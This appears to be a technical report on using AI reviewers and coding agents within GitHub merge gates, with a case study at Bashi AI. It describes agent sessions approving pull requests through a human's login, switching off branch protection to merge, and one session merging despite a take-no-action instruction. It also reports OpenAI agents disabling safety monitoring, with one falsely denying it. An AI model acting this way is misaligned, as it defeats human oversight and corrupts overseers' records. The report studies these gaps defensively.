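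The same wording creates a difficulty when an agent is the author. If the web shop's agent writes a change and Ana approves it, the pull request meets a one-approval rule on GitHub, but again only one trusted person has agreed. With Copilot's agent, the requester rule means that one person asks for the work and another approves it. But asking for a change doesn't amount to agreeing to the code, especially if the requester never reads it. Requiring two human approvals would remove this doubt.

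SOC 2, an audit standard that service companies use to show customers how they protect data, is more flexible. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, is that a company controls its changes, from authorisation and testing through to approval and implementation. As Manji points out, the criterion does not require two people to review each change. His startup chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

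A company could therefore offer an AI approval as part of its SOC 2 evidence, but it would have to describe the control accurately and convince the auditor that the control works. If the company has told the auditor that a second person reviews every change, turning on Copilot's approvals makes that description false. The merge gate would still work as configured, so nobody would get a warning.

### Arguments for and against an AI approver

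The main argument for letting an AI approve pull requests is that human review is often slow and weak. Copilot is available at any hour, and GitHub has removed the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines that once kept it from reviewing very large pull requests. In the web shop's team of two, Copilot could approve Ana's small correction on Ben's day off, which would remove one reason for an administrator to bypass the review requirement.

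An approval under Copilot's own name also leaves a less misleading record than some alternatives, so anyone can later count the changes that only Copilot approved. If a hurried colleague approves without reading, or an agent approves through that colleague's login, GitHub records what looks like an ordinary human review.

In its *Application card* for Copilot agents, however, GitHub advises customers to use the reviewer to supplement human reviews, not to replace them. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that do not exist. This advice predates the September change, and the reviewer may have improved since. But if a repository requires one approval and counts Copilot's, that approval replaces the human review.

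Copilot also depends heavily on what the author gives it. Its prompt includes the pull request's title and description along with the code changes, and *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reports that text in a pull request can influence AI reviewers. Copilot does not see replies to its comments, so it cannot question the author about a suspicious line and weigh the answer. Ben might know that nobody at the shop ever decided to raise the refund limit, but Copilot could have that information only if someone had written it down where Copilot looks.

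How much these objections matter depends on what the approval is for. A wrong approval does little harm if a team just wants a quick check on spelling corrections in its help pages. But a team that wants to limit what an agent can ship needs a separate approver, and an AI reviewer isn't really separate if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer is most useful when it notices what the author missed. Two language models may have learned from much of the same material, so they may overlook the same problems. An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

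If an agent submits 50 harmful changes to a reviewer that catches 80% of them, the reviewer stops 40 and 10 ship. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and so cannot recognise 25 of the changes, but catches 80% of the other 25, it stops only 20 and 30 ship.

In general, if the agent submits N harmful changes, the reviewer is blind to a share b of them, and it catches a share c of the others, the number that ships is

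N × (b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)).

With N = 50, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, this gives 30. Raising c to 1, so that the reviewer catches everything it can recognise, still lets through the 25 it cannot.

A second reviewer helps much more if it misses different changes from the first. In this example, a second AI reviewer with the same blind spots could stop only the 5 recognisable changes that the first let through. If it caught 80% of them, it would stop 4 and leave 26 harmful changes. A person who caught only half of all harmful changes, but whose misses were independent of the first reviewer's, would leave 15.

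A reviewer's score on a general test can overstate how well it checks a particular agent. It might catch 80% of the harmful changes in a collection by many authors but only 40% of those from an agent built on a model similar to its own. To find out how well a reviewer checks its agent, a team needs to test the reviewer on that agent's mistakes.

Copilot's agent already runs Copilot's reviewer on its own work before it finishes and tries to fix what the review finds, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). This probably improves the code, but it makes a later approval from the same reviewer less informative. In the example, if the agent withdrew or repaired the 20 harmful changes that the first review caught, the other 30 would reach the gate, and a second review by the same reviewer would stop only 4 of them. The reviewer's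 apparent catch rate would fall from 40% to about 13%, because it had already caught most of the harmful changes it could detect.

Only testing can show how far Copilot's agent and reviewer share blind spots, and a team has little control over the overlap. People can choose a model when they ask the agent for further changes in a comment, as GitHub explains, but GitHub selects the reviewer's mix of models and does not let customers change it. A team therefore cannot deliberately pair the agent with a reviewer that uses a different model. Even different models may make the same mistake if both read the same wrong statement in `AGENTS.md`.

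People share blind spots too. Ana and Ben may both misunderstand how refunds work because the same colleague explained it to them. But a person can check a change against sources that neither model has, such as a conversation with the customer who complained about the delivery charge.

### Approval and veto

An AI reviewer can block a merge without having the power to approve one. OpenAI now sends every engineer's pull request through an automated AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack. OpenAI rates its review models as "superhuman" for correctness and security, but the reviewer can block merges whether or not that rating is right. If it misses a harmful change, the change still has to meet whatever other conditions OpenAI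 sets.

Counting an AI reviewer's approval can widen what ships, because it gives a change another way to meet an existing condition, whereas a veto adds a condition to the gate and can only narrow what ships. Suppose a person catches 60% of the 50 harmful changes in the example, the AI reviewer catches 40% because of the blind spots described above, and their misses are independent.

| Merge rule | Harmful changes that ship, out of 50 |
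|---|---|
| A person must approve | 20 |
| A person must approve, and the AI can block | 12 |
| The AI's approval is enough, and a person decides only if the AI declines | 38 |

With the veto, the person lets 20 harmful changes through and the AI then stops 8 of them, so 12 ship. With the counted approval, the AI lets 30 through, and the person sees only the other 20 and wrongly approves 8 of those, so 38 ship. The person alone would have let 20 through, so the same AI reviewer reduces the harm when it has a veto but nearly doubles it when its approval counts. The damage might be smaller in practice because the person could read the AI's objections, but this would help with only the 20 changes the person sees.

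GitHub's September change allowed Copilot's approval to count but did not give Copilot a veto. By default, Copilot leaves comments that do not block a merge. A team can give an AI reviewer a veto by running it as a required check that fails when the reviewer objects, as long as the team also specifies which app must report the result.

A veto based on a false alarm holds up a good change, so someone needs the power to override vetoes. An agent with that power could ignore them.

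People may also read less carefully once they know an AI is checking the code. If the person in the example caught only 20% of the harmful changes, 40 would get past them. The AI would stop 16 of those and 24 would ship, more than the 20 that shipped when the person reviewed carefully and alone. This risk is relevant to OpenAI, where engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux argues that AI review shifts people's attention from reviewing code to earlier discussions about intent and design. Those discussions may prevent bad ideas, but they happen before the code exists, so they cannot catch a harmful line that an agent adds later.

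## Bashi AI: approvals that agents submitted through a person's account

At Bashi AI, a fintech startup, coding agents approved pull requests through the GitHub account of Adam Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded all of these approvals as Manji's, whereas an approval from Copilot's reviewer appears under Copilot's name. In October 2026 Manji published a study of the company's records, covering the 786 pull requests that the company merged in its product repository between 21 July, when the team created it, and 16 October.

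Bashi AI is a London company whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers from confidential financial documents. Prospective clients asked how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It wanted GitHub's records to show that someone other than the author had approved each change. The records showed which account had approved a change, but not whether a person had made the approval.

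### Three people and many agent sessions

The engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers, who write code and review pull requests. All their agent sessions ran Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Manji ran many sessions in parallel and gave them different jobs. An orchestrator session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, drafted messages for Manji and relayed approvals. Other sessions each worked on one feature or data task.

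No agent had its own GitHub identity. Manji's sessions used his login (the "lead account" in the study), and the engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins. The lead account could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection.

Branch protection on main and production required a passing run of a check called `test` and one approval from an account other than the author's. GitHub also dismissed approvals when someone pushed new commits. These rules were stricter than the web shop's weak configuration, but they did not require a code owner's approval or bar the last pusher from approving.

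The agents routinely approved and merged pull requests with two scripts. The project-management session ran one that read the checks on a pull request's head commit and, if all had passed, submitted an approval through the lead account. The orchestrator ran the other, which took a list of approved pull requests, brought each branch up to date, waited for `test` and merged.

The team tightened the rule in steps. Until 27 September, which Manji calls the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but suspended it for some merges. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force. Manji calls the period from 28 September onwards the gated phase.

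### Matching GitHub's records to session transcripts

Manji counted 657 of the 786 pull requests, or 84%, as agent work. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker, such as a line in a commit naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead account, and Manji included them because his agent sessions opened nearly all of his pull requests. The remaining pull requests were 63 from a bot that updates dependencies and 66 unmarked ones from the engineers' accounts. Agents may have helped with those 66 as well, since the engineers marked agent work inconsistently.

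To find out what had used the lead account, Manji searched the saved transcripts of his Claude Code sessions for commands that open, approve or merge a pull request. He matched each approval or merge command to an event on GitHub that followed within ten minutes, or within four hours if the command ran a script that waits for checks. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were correct. In the other, an agent had still performed the merge, but with a later command.

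The transcripts also supported his assumption about unmarked pull requests. A session had opened 330 of the 342 that he could check.

Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September. They cover the whole gated phase, but Manji had transcripts only from his own machine, not the engineers'.

### The core gate property

Manji did not take GitHub's enforcement on trust. For each merge he recomputed from the records whether the evidence had been in place, using a test he calls the core gate property. A merge has the property if an account other than the author's had approved the head commit before the merge, and `test` had passed on that same commit before the merge. In simplified form:

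```
head = the pull request's last commit

approved = there is a review of head where
             the state is APPROVED (not dismissed),
             the reviewer is not the author,
             the reviewer submitted it before the merge,
             and it is that reviewer's latest review before the merge

run      = the latest run of "test" on head
             that started before the merge

checked  = run exists, succeeded, and finished before the merge

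result   = approved and checked
```

The time conditions exclude evidence that arrived too late to justify the merge. If `test` fails, someone merges anyway, and a second run passes an hour later, the merge still lacks the property. By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt of a check, so Manji fetched every attempt to stop a rerun from hiding an earlier failure.

The table applies the test to two invented pull requests at the web shop. Ana's account opened both and Ben's account approved both.

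| | Delivery fix | Higher refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head commit at the merge | A | D |
| Ben's approval | 10:20, for commit A | 11:10, for commit C |
| `test` on the head commit | Started 10:01, passed 10:06 | Started 11:13, passed 11:18 |
| Merge | 10:25 | 11:14 |
| Approved? | Yes | No: the approval is for C |
| Checked? | Yes | No: the run finished after the merge |
| **Core gate property** | **Holds** | **Fails** |

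In the second case, Ben approved commit C, then Ana's agent added commit D and merged a minute after `test` started on D. GitHub would have blocked this on a protected branch with Bashi AI's settings, so a failure like this suggests that enforcement did not apply to the merge.

Excluding the dependency bot's merges, the property held for 103 of 391 merges in the setup period. Tests were rarely the reason it failed, since `test` had passed before 379 of those merges. In most failures, nobody else had approved the change (264 merges), and in 22 the approval was for an earlier revision. In the five days from 28 September, the property held for 41 of 59 merges. It failed for the other 18 mainly because agents were switching the rule off for individual merges.

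The records indicate that in the two weeks from 3 October, all 263 merges into main had an approval and a passing check for exactly the code in the pull request, as the company's own control required. Six other merges did not meet this requirement, but they went into working branches that the gate did not cover.

### 71 merges on a session's approval

In the gated phase, the lead account approved 86 pull requests, not counting the bot's, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted every one of those approvals. Manji found 88 approval commands in all, of which 57 ran the script that first checked the test results and 31 submitted the approval directly.

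Among the 263 merges into main from 3 October, 71 (27%) rested only on an approval of this kind.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Lead account, through a session | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| Lead account, through a session | An engineer's, without markers | 14 |

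Approvals submitted by a session were far more common than 27% on the engineers' own pull requests. The engineers' accounts opened 78 of the pull requests in the table, and 71 of those merged on such an approval. The other engineer's account approved only seven. This happened because GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull requests. The lead account had opened most of the pull requests, so only an engineer's account could approve those, and the lead account usually approved the ones the engineers opened.

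In each of the 57 marked pull requests, one agent worked on the change and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows two people. The 14 unmarked ones may be similar, because the lack of a marker doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

Agents also carried out most of the merges. Again excluding the bot's merges, the lead account made 317 of the 332 in the gated phase. Manji traced 310 of those 317 to a command or script that a session had run, but found no such source for the other seven.

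The core gate property cannot detect any of this. If a session using Ben's login had approved the web shop's delivery fix at 10:20, the algorithm would read the same values and the merge would still pass.

### Whose decision it was

Manji decided to accept some of the 71 merged changes himself, and a session passed on his decision. He left the decision on others to sessions that he had told to look for reasons to reject the code. He didn't record which were which, so anywhere from none to all 71 of the changes could have been merged without a human decision.

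GitHub's record of a review does not show whether a person or an agent submitted it. According to GitHub's documentation, the record contains the reviewer's account, the text of the review, its state, the time and the commit it refers to. An approval that an agent session submits with Manji's login therefore has his username and the account type "User", as if he had clicked the button. The transcripts show which session submitted the approval and what its own review of the code had found, but not whether Manji read the change or who decided to accept it.

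The commit recorded with an approval may not be the one that was reviewed. A program that submits a review can name the commit it examined, but if it leaves the field empty, GitHub fills in the most recent one. If a session reads revision A, someone pushes revision B, and the session then approves without naming a commit, GitHub would record an approval of B. That approval would count under the core gate property even though the session never saw B.

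An auditor can't tell whether a person approved each of these 71 changes. The study does show, however, that the rule failed as a permission boundary on the engineers' pull requests. An agent could write a change under an engineer's login, a second session could approve it through the lead account, and a third could merge it. Manji may have chosen to make a decision along the way, but the gate didn't require one.

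The gate did more to limit the agents that worked under Manji's login. GitHub treated Manji as the author of the pull requests they opened, so they could not approve them. Those 185 merges each needed an approval from an engineer's account, which these agents did not use, at least as long as they did not change the settings. Whether a person gave that approval depended on how the engineers worked.

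### What the engineers read and what they delegated

Manji asked the two engineers five questions on 18 October, and each answered without seeing the other's replies. The study calls the engineers E1 and E2. For three of the questions, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale up to 5.

| Statement, in brief | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line of agent-built pull requests | 3 | 4 |
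| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know when an agent prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

E1 reads much of each change, but not every line. E1's review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then reads their findings and the exact text that would appear under E1's name, and decides whether to post it. E1 also relies on agents and automated checks to confirm that a change has stayed the same since the last approval and that the author has applied earlier suggestions. E1 decides whether to block a change and which problems deserve a follow-up. E2 checks the tests that the coding agent wrote and looks for overengineering.

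So the 192 merges approved through engineers' accounts can't be treated as purely human reviews when comparing them with the 71. E1 says a person made the decision each time, which Manji can't establish for approvals from his own account. But a person who checks an agent's findings mostly checks what the agent noticed. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer with the author's blind spots caught 20 of 50 harmful changes. Someone who only confirmed or rejected its findings could not raise that number, and could lower it by rejecting a correct finding.

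E1's checks go beyond that, because E1 tests the agents' findings against real data and repeated runs. On one pull request, a test that had passed in the automated run failed three of the five times E1 ran it. E1 called it "green by luck", and the author's side fixed it before the merge. E2 independently made a similar distinction, saying that review had mattered when E2 tested a change against something outside it, such as boundary values, and had added little when E2 just read the code "like a model would". Two people's recollections can't show how often such checks happen, but they suggest where a human reviewer adds something that a second model might not.

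In the gated phase, the engineers' accounts gave 259 approvals, including some on the bot's pull requests, with a median of 6.5 per day on days when an engineer approved anything. E1 described approving a change again after a routine branch update as "close to zero effort". Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests in this phase, up from 2.7% before it, but this rate doesn't show how closely anyone read the other pull requests.

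### Approvals with a condition attached

On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The precondition was a fix to the agents' code, which would have accepted an invalid figure as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through the lead account without the fix. E1 later opened a separate pull request to correct one of them. These merges came just after the study's cutoff, so they are not among the 263.

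E1's review had identified the problem, but its condition was lost because the gate has no way to represent one. GitHub's API lets a reviewer approve, request changes or comment, but not approve conditionally. The gate counts an approval regardless of the text submitted with it. A colleague merging by hand might have read that text first, but a script that checks only for approval and passing tests will merge immediately. Manji recommends that reviewers put conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

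### How far the study can be relied on

The evidence comes from one three-person startup, and the rule was fully in force for only two weeks of the period it covers. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. He also manages both engineers he surveyed, which may have softened their answers. Claude helped him analyse the data and draft the paper, though he checked every reported figure himself. The company will not release the transcripts, which contain confidential material, and no auditor has assessed the evidence.

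Manji had little reason to exaggerate the finding about the 86 approvals, since it is an awkward admission about his own account. The finding is also useful without a large sample, because any team whose agents use people's logins on GitHub will have the same gap in its records. The study can't show how many teams work this way. Manji also did not compare defects in the 71 changes with defects in the others, so the study doesn't show whether the 71 were worse or whether a human approval would have stopped any of them.

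Merges rose from 45 to 129 a week in the gated phase, and the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22 hours. He also cautions that the review rule may not explain either change, because in the same weeks the team changed its test setup, began merging pull requests one at a time and worked through a backlog.

### Remedies that the company had not tested

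Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, raises the possibility that Bashi AI made a plain least-privilege mistake by giving its agents more access than their work required. That criticism is largely fair for the settings, since a coding agent has no need to change branch protection, but less fair for the approvals, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also allows approving them. The agents could still have submitted all 71 approvals through the lead's account if it had lacked administrator rights.

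Manji's main proposal is therefore to combine the people-only code-owner file with a separate identity for each agent role. He also wants only people to be able to change the protection settings. He cites another software project that moved its agent to a separate GitHub App in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

The code-owner rule works only if agents can no longer use the owners' logins. The team would have to remove those credentials from everywhere a session can reach, including the command-line tools on the machine where the sessions run, and people would have to approve pull requests some other way.

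If the rule had applied from 3 October, a person would have had to spend time approving the 71 changes personally, about five a day over the two weeks. An engineer's account already gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when it gave any, so the extra load seems manageable for a third reviewer. A busy team could still be tempted to approve changes without reading them.

Giving the agents their own accounts would also remove a protection that Bashi AI had by accident. GitHub would no longer treat Manji as the author of the agents' pull requests, so he could ask for a change and approve it himself. The 185 merges that needed an engineer's approval would no longer need one. Copilot's requester rule does not cover Claude Code, so to keep the protection, the team would have to require two human approvals, or one from someone who does not direct the agents. Bashi AI has only two people besides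 Manji, and both direct agents of their own.

For each approval and merge, Manji wants a record of which session submitted it and who made the decision. A note written by the agent is weak evidence, because an agent that wrongly believes it has permission will write the same note as one that has it. The record is good evidence only if it comes through a channel that the agent can't use, such as an approval from an identity that no agent holds.

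His checklist also includes a session identifier in the text of every review. This would help a team trace what happened, but an agent could enter the wrong identifier, and GitHub lets a program with write access to pull requests change a review's summary after submission. The identifier is more useful if a system outside the agent ties it to the agent's account. Copilot comes close to this for commits. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of how coding tools assign responsibility, Copilot's commits are signed, link to the session's log, and name the requester only as co-author. This identifies who asked for the code, but not who decided to accept it.

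Tools also differ in whose name they use. *Where Accountability Lives* contrasts Copilot's commits with comments posted through the coding agent Devin. When a user writes a comment in Devin's review interface, Devin posts it under that user's GitHub identity. A team that uses several tools therefore has to find out what a person's name on GitHub indicates for each one.

Anthropic now offers a check that treats approvals by people and by Claude differently. According to its documentation, *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve. This can keep an approval under Claude's own name from counting as a person's. But if the check recognises people by their GitHub accounts, it would still count an approval from a session using Manji's login as Manji's.

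Manji also suggests that a team write down what its reviewers assert when they approve a change. Going by E1's answers, an approval at Bashi AI means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they read every line. A client who assumes a line-by-line reading would be mistaken, even about the approvals that engineers submitted personally.

By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to assume that he approved those changes himself. He plans to disclose in the company's SOC 2 system description that agents submitted approvals. Three days after the cutoff, the agents were still using his account, and he intended to give them their own identity before the auditor tested the company's controls.

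## When agents can change the review rules or work outside them

Bashi AI's agents could approve pull requests with Manji's login, which also had administrator rights. An agent could therefore switch off the approval requirement, merge a change and switch the requirement back on. Required approval limits an agent only if the agent cannot change the rules that make approval necessary. Those rules are defined in the platform's settings, files in the repository, and scripts that read the results of reviews and checks. Different permissions control each of these, so a team that has secured one may have left another open.

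### Settings on the platform

The review settings determine which branches the rules cover, how many approvals a change needs, which checks must pass and who may bypass these requirements. An account that can edit the settings can merge without anyone's approval by lowering the required number of approvals to zero, merging, and then raising it again. Afterwards the settings look the same as before, so a daily inspection would probably miss the change.

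A log of settings changes would show the suspension, but a team may not have one. GitHub's branch-protection record shows only the current settings, and Bashi AI's plan did not include access to the audit log through GitHub's API. Manji had to reconstruct the history from session transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write. The transcripts don't include changes made on GitHub's website.

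To close this route, a team has to let only people change the review settings. On GitHub, that means giving no agent administrator access or the custom role that can edit repository rules. A company whose developers administer their own repositories can also set rules for the whole organisation or enterprise. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes how to require approval from named teams at these levels. An agent using the login of someone who administers a single repository could not edit those rules.

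### Files in the repository

Other rules are ordinary files, including the code-owner file, the workflows that define checks, any script that sorts changes by risk, and the tests. Anyone with write access can propose a change to them. A harmful change, such as a higher refund limit, can then get through in two pull requests. The first weakens a rule and looks like housekeeping, so a reviewer who would have questioned the higher limit approves it. The second raises the limit under the weaker rule. Both have the approvals they need, but nobody responsible for refunds approved the second one.

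Human code owners for the rule files prevent the first step, as long as the protection covers every place a rule file can be. GitHub looks for `CODEOWNERS` in three directories in a fixed order and uses the first file it finds. A team that protects only its existing file could lose that protection if someone adds another `CODEOWNERS` file in a directory GitHub searches earlier. The web shop avoids this because its maintainers own the whole `.github` directory, which GitHub searches first.

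A stricter option is to keep agents from changing the rule files at all. In private and internal repositories on a paid plan, GitHub can reject any push that changes files at listed paths, unless the account pushing is on a bypass list. This blocks the change before anyone has to review it.

But agents change these files as part of ordinary work. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents in public repositories, using data up to October 2025. Of these, 2,383 changed the files that define automated tests and releases, and developers merged 67.77% of them, compared with 71.80% of the rest. A ban would therefore block a good deal of work that teams want. Requiring approval from a named human team is a more practical rule for these files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025), which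 introduced this option, gives an example that requires two approvals from one team for workflow files.

Ghaleb also found that automated runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the pull request had changed these files (75.59% and 74.87%). He takes this as evidence that the agents' changes are reliable. It is weaker evidence that the agents left the checks intact, because a check that no longer tests anything also succeeds.

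The contents of a check can change while its name stays the same. On 7 October Bashi AI split its required check into several parallel jobs, followed by a final job that kept the name `test`. GitHub still required `test`, which now covered a different set of jobs. This change was legitimate, but an agent could remove a check's contents in the same way. Manji recommends keeping a history of what the required check contains, because GitHub's record of a pass does not include that information.

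Tests are the hardest of these files to protect because agents need to edit them to do their job, and the same edit can be right or wrong depending on the reason for it. If the web shop has a test that expects a delivery charge at exactly 50 euros, a correct fix has to change that test, but an agent trying only to make the check pass would change it too.

The available figures don't suggest that agents are especially likely to delete tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving an agent had 0.51 to 0.77 times the odds of deleting tests, and 0.70 to 0.76 times the odds of modifying them, compared with pull requests that didn't involve one. These figures don't show whether the edits made the tests weaker. The paper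 also cites a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behavior. A merge gate would also miss this problem, because it registers only whether tests pass.

A team can assign human owners to a small set of tests and let agents edit the rest. The web shop might do this for its tests of refund limits and customer data. Ana or Ben would have to approve any change to what those tests require, while an agent could still adjust the test for delivery charges under the ordinary rule.

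### Scripts that read the results

Bashi AI's agents approved and merged pull requests through scripts, and a script becomes part of the rules once something depends on its output. If a merge script misreads a failed test as a pass, GitHub still blocks the merge, as long as enforcement is on. The same error in an approval script can do more harm, because GitHub records a valid approval. An agent that could edit the approval script could make it approve every pull request, using a credential the agent might not otherwise have.

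The merge script should therefore run from a version that a person has approved, not from a copy the agent is working on, and it should have only the permissions it needs. It doesn't need to change branch protection, and if it can, everyone who can edit or run it has an administrator's power over the review rules.

### The incidents at Bashi AI

On 19 August, an agent session at Bashi AI was told to do research, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the session's report. Administrators could still merge without approval at the time, so the instruction was the only limit on the session. The review gate added later would have stopped the session from merging unapproved pull requests, but it could still have disobeyed its instructions by merging ones that someone else had approved.

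At 12:59 UTC on 25 September, an agent session turned on the setting that applies the review rule to administrators. Another session turned it off at 14:03. That session and its subagents then merged nine pull requests as administrators before turning the setting back on at 16:19. Nobody had approved any of the ten pull requests merged that day.

The suspensions then became much shorter. On 29 September a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September the company was working on a security problem under a recorded emergency change. First a separate script and then the regular merge script removed enforcement for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. They did this for merges into main and for one release to production.

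With enforcement off, only the merge script still checked the test results, and on 1 October it misread them. After a failed job ran again, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of `test` on the head commit. It merged four pull requests that the change log recorded as passing, although three had a failed run of `test` and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and also failed on main that day, so the changes may not have caused the failures.

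The company changed the script to read the named check on the head commit. From 3 October, branch protection stayed on as a second barrier. The transcripts show no later suspension of the approval or check requirement.

On 14 October agents had a redesign of the product's front end ready as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below it. Only the bottom one was to merge into main. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, writing a review for each. The orchestrator session then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the branch below it.

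Each of these merges added a commit to the pull request below. As a result, the orchestrator merged six of the seven pull requests when the engineer's approval applied to an older revision and `test` had not started on the new one. Checks on those six began 8 to 11 minutes after they were merged, and all passed. GitHub blocked none of the merges because branch protection covered only main and production.

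The gate did work when the combined change reached main. The merges had altered the bottom pull request, so GitHub dismissed its approval. The new revision changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer approved it about 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, and `test` passed on it before it entered main. No unapproved code shipped, although the engineer may have read the whole less closely after approving the parts.

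Bashi AI could have protected the working branches too, but that would have required more approvals. Under the rules for main, each merge would have dismissed the approval on the pull request below it, so the engineer would have had to approve the stack again one pull request at a time. Requiring approval only for the combined change is reasonable as long as no working branch deploys to the live servers.

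### Exceptions, violations and merges outside the rule

These events relate differently to the company's own rule, which the team began working under on 28 September. The rule covered changes entering main and releases entering production, but deliberately excluded merges between working branches.

| Date | Event | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | A research session merged two pull requests | Before the rule applied |
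| 25 September | Agents merged nine pull requests with enforcement off | Before the rule applied |
| 29 September | A script merged one pull request with required approvals at zero | Violation, made as a deliberate exception |
| 30 September and 1 October | Scripts made 16 merges with enforcement suspended | Violations, made under a recorded emergency change |
| 28 September to 2 October | One merge into a working branch had no prior approval | Not covered |
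| 14 October | Seven merges into working branches, six without valid evidence | Not covered |

The table covers all 18 merges made without the required evidence in the five days from 28 September. Sixteen went into main, one was a release to production, and one went into a working branch. None was approved beforehand, though fourteen were approved later. The other four never were. The 18 include the four merges with misread checks.

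Manji counts the 17 merges into main and production as violations even though they were deliberate exceptions. SOC 2 provides for emergency changes, so an auditor would want to know how the company handled them. If the company has documented its emergency procedure, the 13 merges that someone later approved should be easier to defend than the four that nobody approved.

Mandatory review is a permission boundary only if agents can't lift the rule themselves, even with someone's authorisation. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, regardless of who had decided on it. At Bashi AI, the login that agents used for merging could also lift the rule that blocked them. Teams need a way to make emergency exceptions, and these are compatible with a boundary if only a person can carry them out.

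### Instructions without a mechanism

Bashi AI mostly responded to its agents' mistakes by writing more instructions. Between 21 September and 8 October, it added 45 standing corrections to files that later sessions would read. Mechanisms enforced 3 of them and partly enforced another 7. The other 35 existed only as text. A model helped classify the corrections and no second person checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

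A written correction works only if the session receives the file and follows it. The session of 19 August had received a clear instruction and merged anyway. A small experiment also supports distinguishing advice from enforcement. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that a gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests agents sent to it. There were too few attempts to tell whether a written rules file changed the agents' behavior.

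Instructions are still useful because they can prevent wasted work and because platform settings can't express everything a team wants. But a correction about who may merge or which test result counts concerns the review gate, and the team can usually enforce it with a permission or a script.

### Agents that weakened monitoring at OpenAI

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). While making a repair, one agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the company's chat, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. While migrating a program, the other agent removed the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result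 would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

In both cases, the agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read an ordinary coding instruction as a reason not to. An agent can therefore weaken a control without being told to attack it. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Because these systems monitor what agents do and are not merge gates, the cases do not show that OpenAI's code review failed.

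A team can set an agent's permissions without knowing whether the agent misreads instructions or deliberately avoids oversight, because in either case it can switch off only the controls its credentials let it change. The motive matters more when the team judges the agent's later reports. If an agent may deny having removed a control, its report is poor evidence that the control is still there, and the team has to check the settings and the code directly.

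### Rules that cover their own changes

Many teams want human approval only for risky changes, so something has to decide which changes are risky. In a design by Mirage Security, a script decides, and changes to the script itself count as high-risk, so they require a person's approval.

Suppose the web shop uses such a script. It marks changes to payments and refunds as high-risk, so Ana or Ben must approve them. An AI reviewer can approve everything else. If the script does not mark changes to itself as high-risk, an agent can propose taking refunds off the list. The script rates this change as low-risk, and the AI reviewer approves it. The agent then raises the refund limit, and that change is now rated low-risk too. Every approval followed the rules in force at the time, but no person reviewed either change. If the script marks changes to itself as high-risk, the first change goes to Ana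 or Ben.

Listing the script protects it only if the version already on main evaluates every proposed change, including changes to the script itself. Otherwise, a pull request could remove both refunds and the script from the list, and the new version would rate that same pull request as low-risk. GitHub reads code-owner files from the base branch, but Copilot's reviewer reads its instructions from the proposed branch.

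A review rule can apply to changes to itself without paradox. A new version takes effect only if it passes review under the existing one, much as a club's members follow its current rules to amend them.

The workflow file that runs the script needs the same protection, because an agent that could edit it could have the check report "low-risk" without running the script at all. So does any file from which the script reads its list of paths. A team can look for gaps like these with a simple procedure:

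1. List everything an agent can change without a person's approval.
2. Add everything whose protection depends on something already on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

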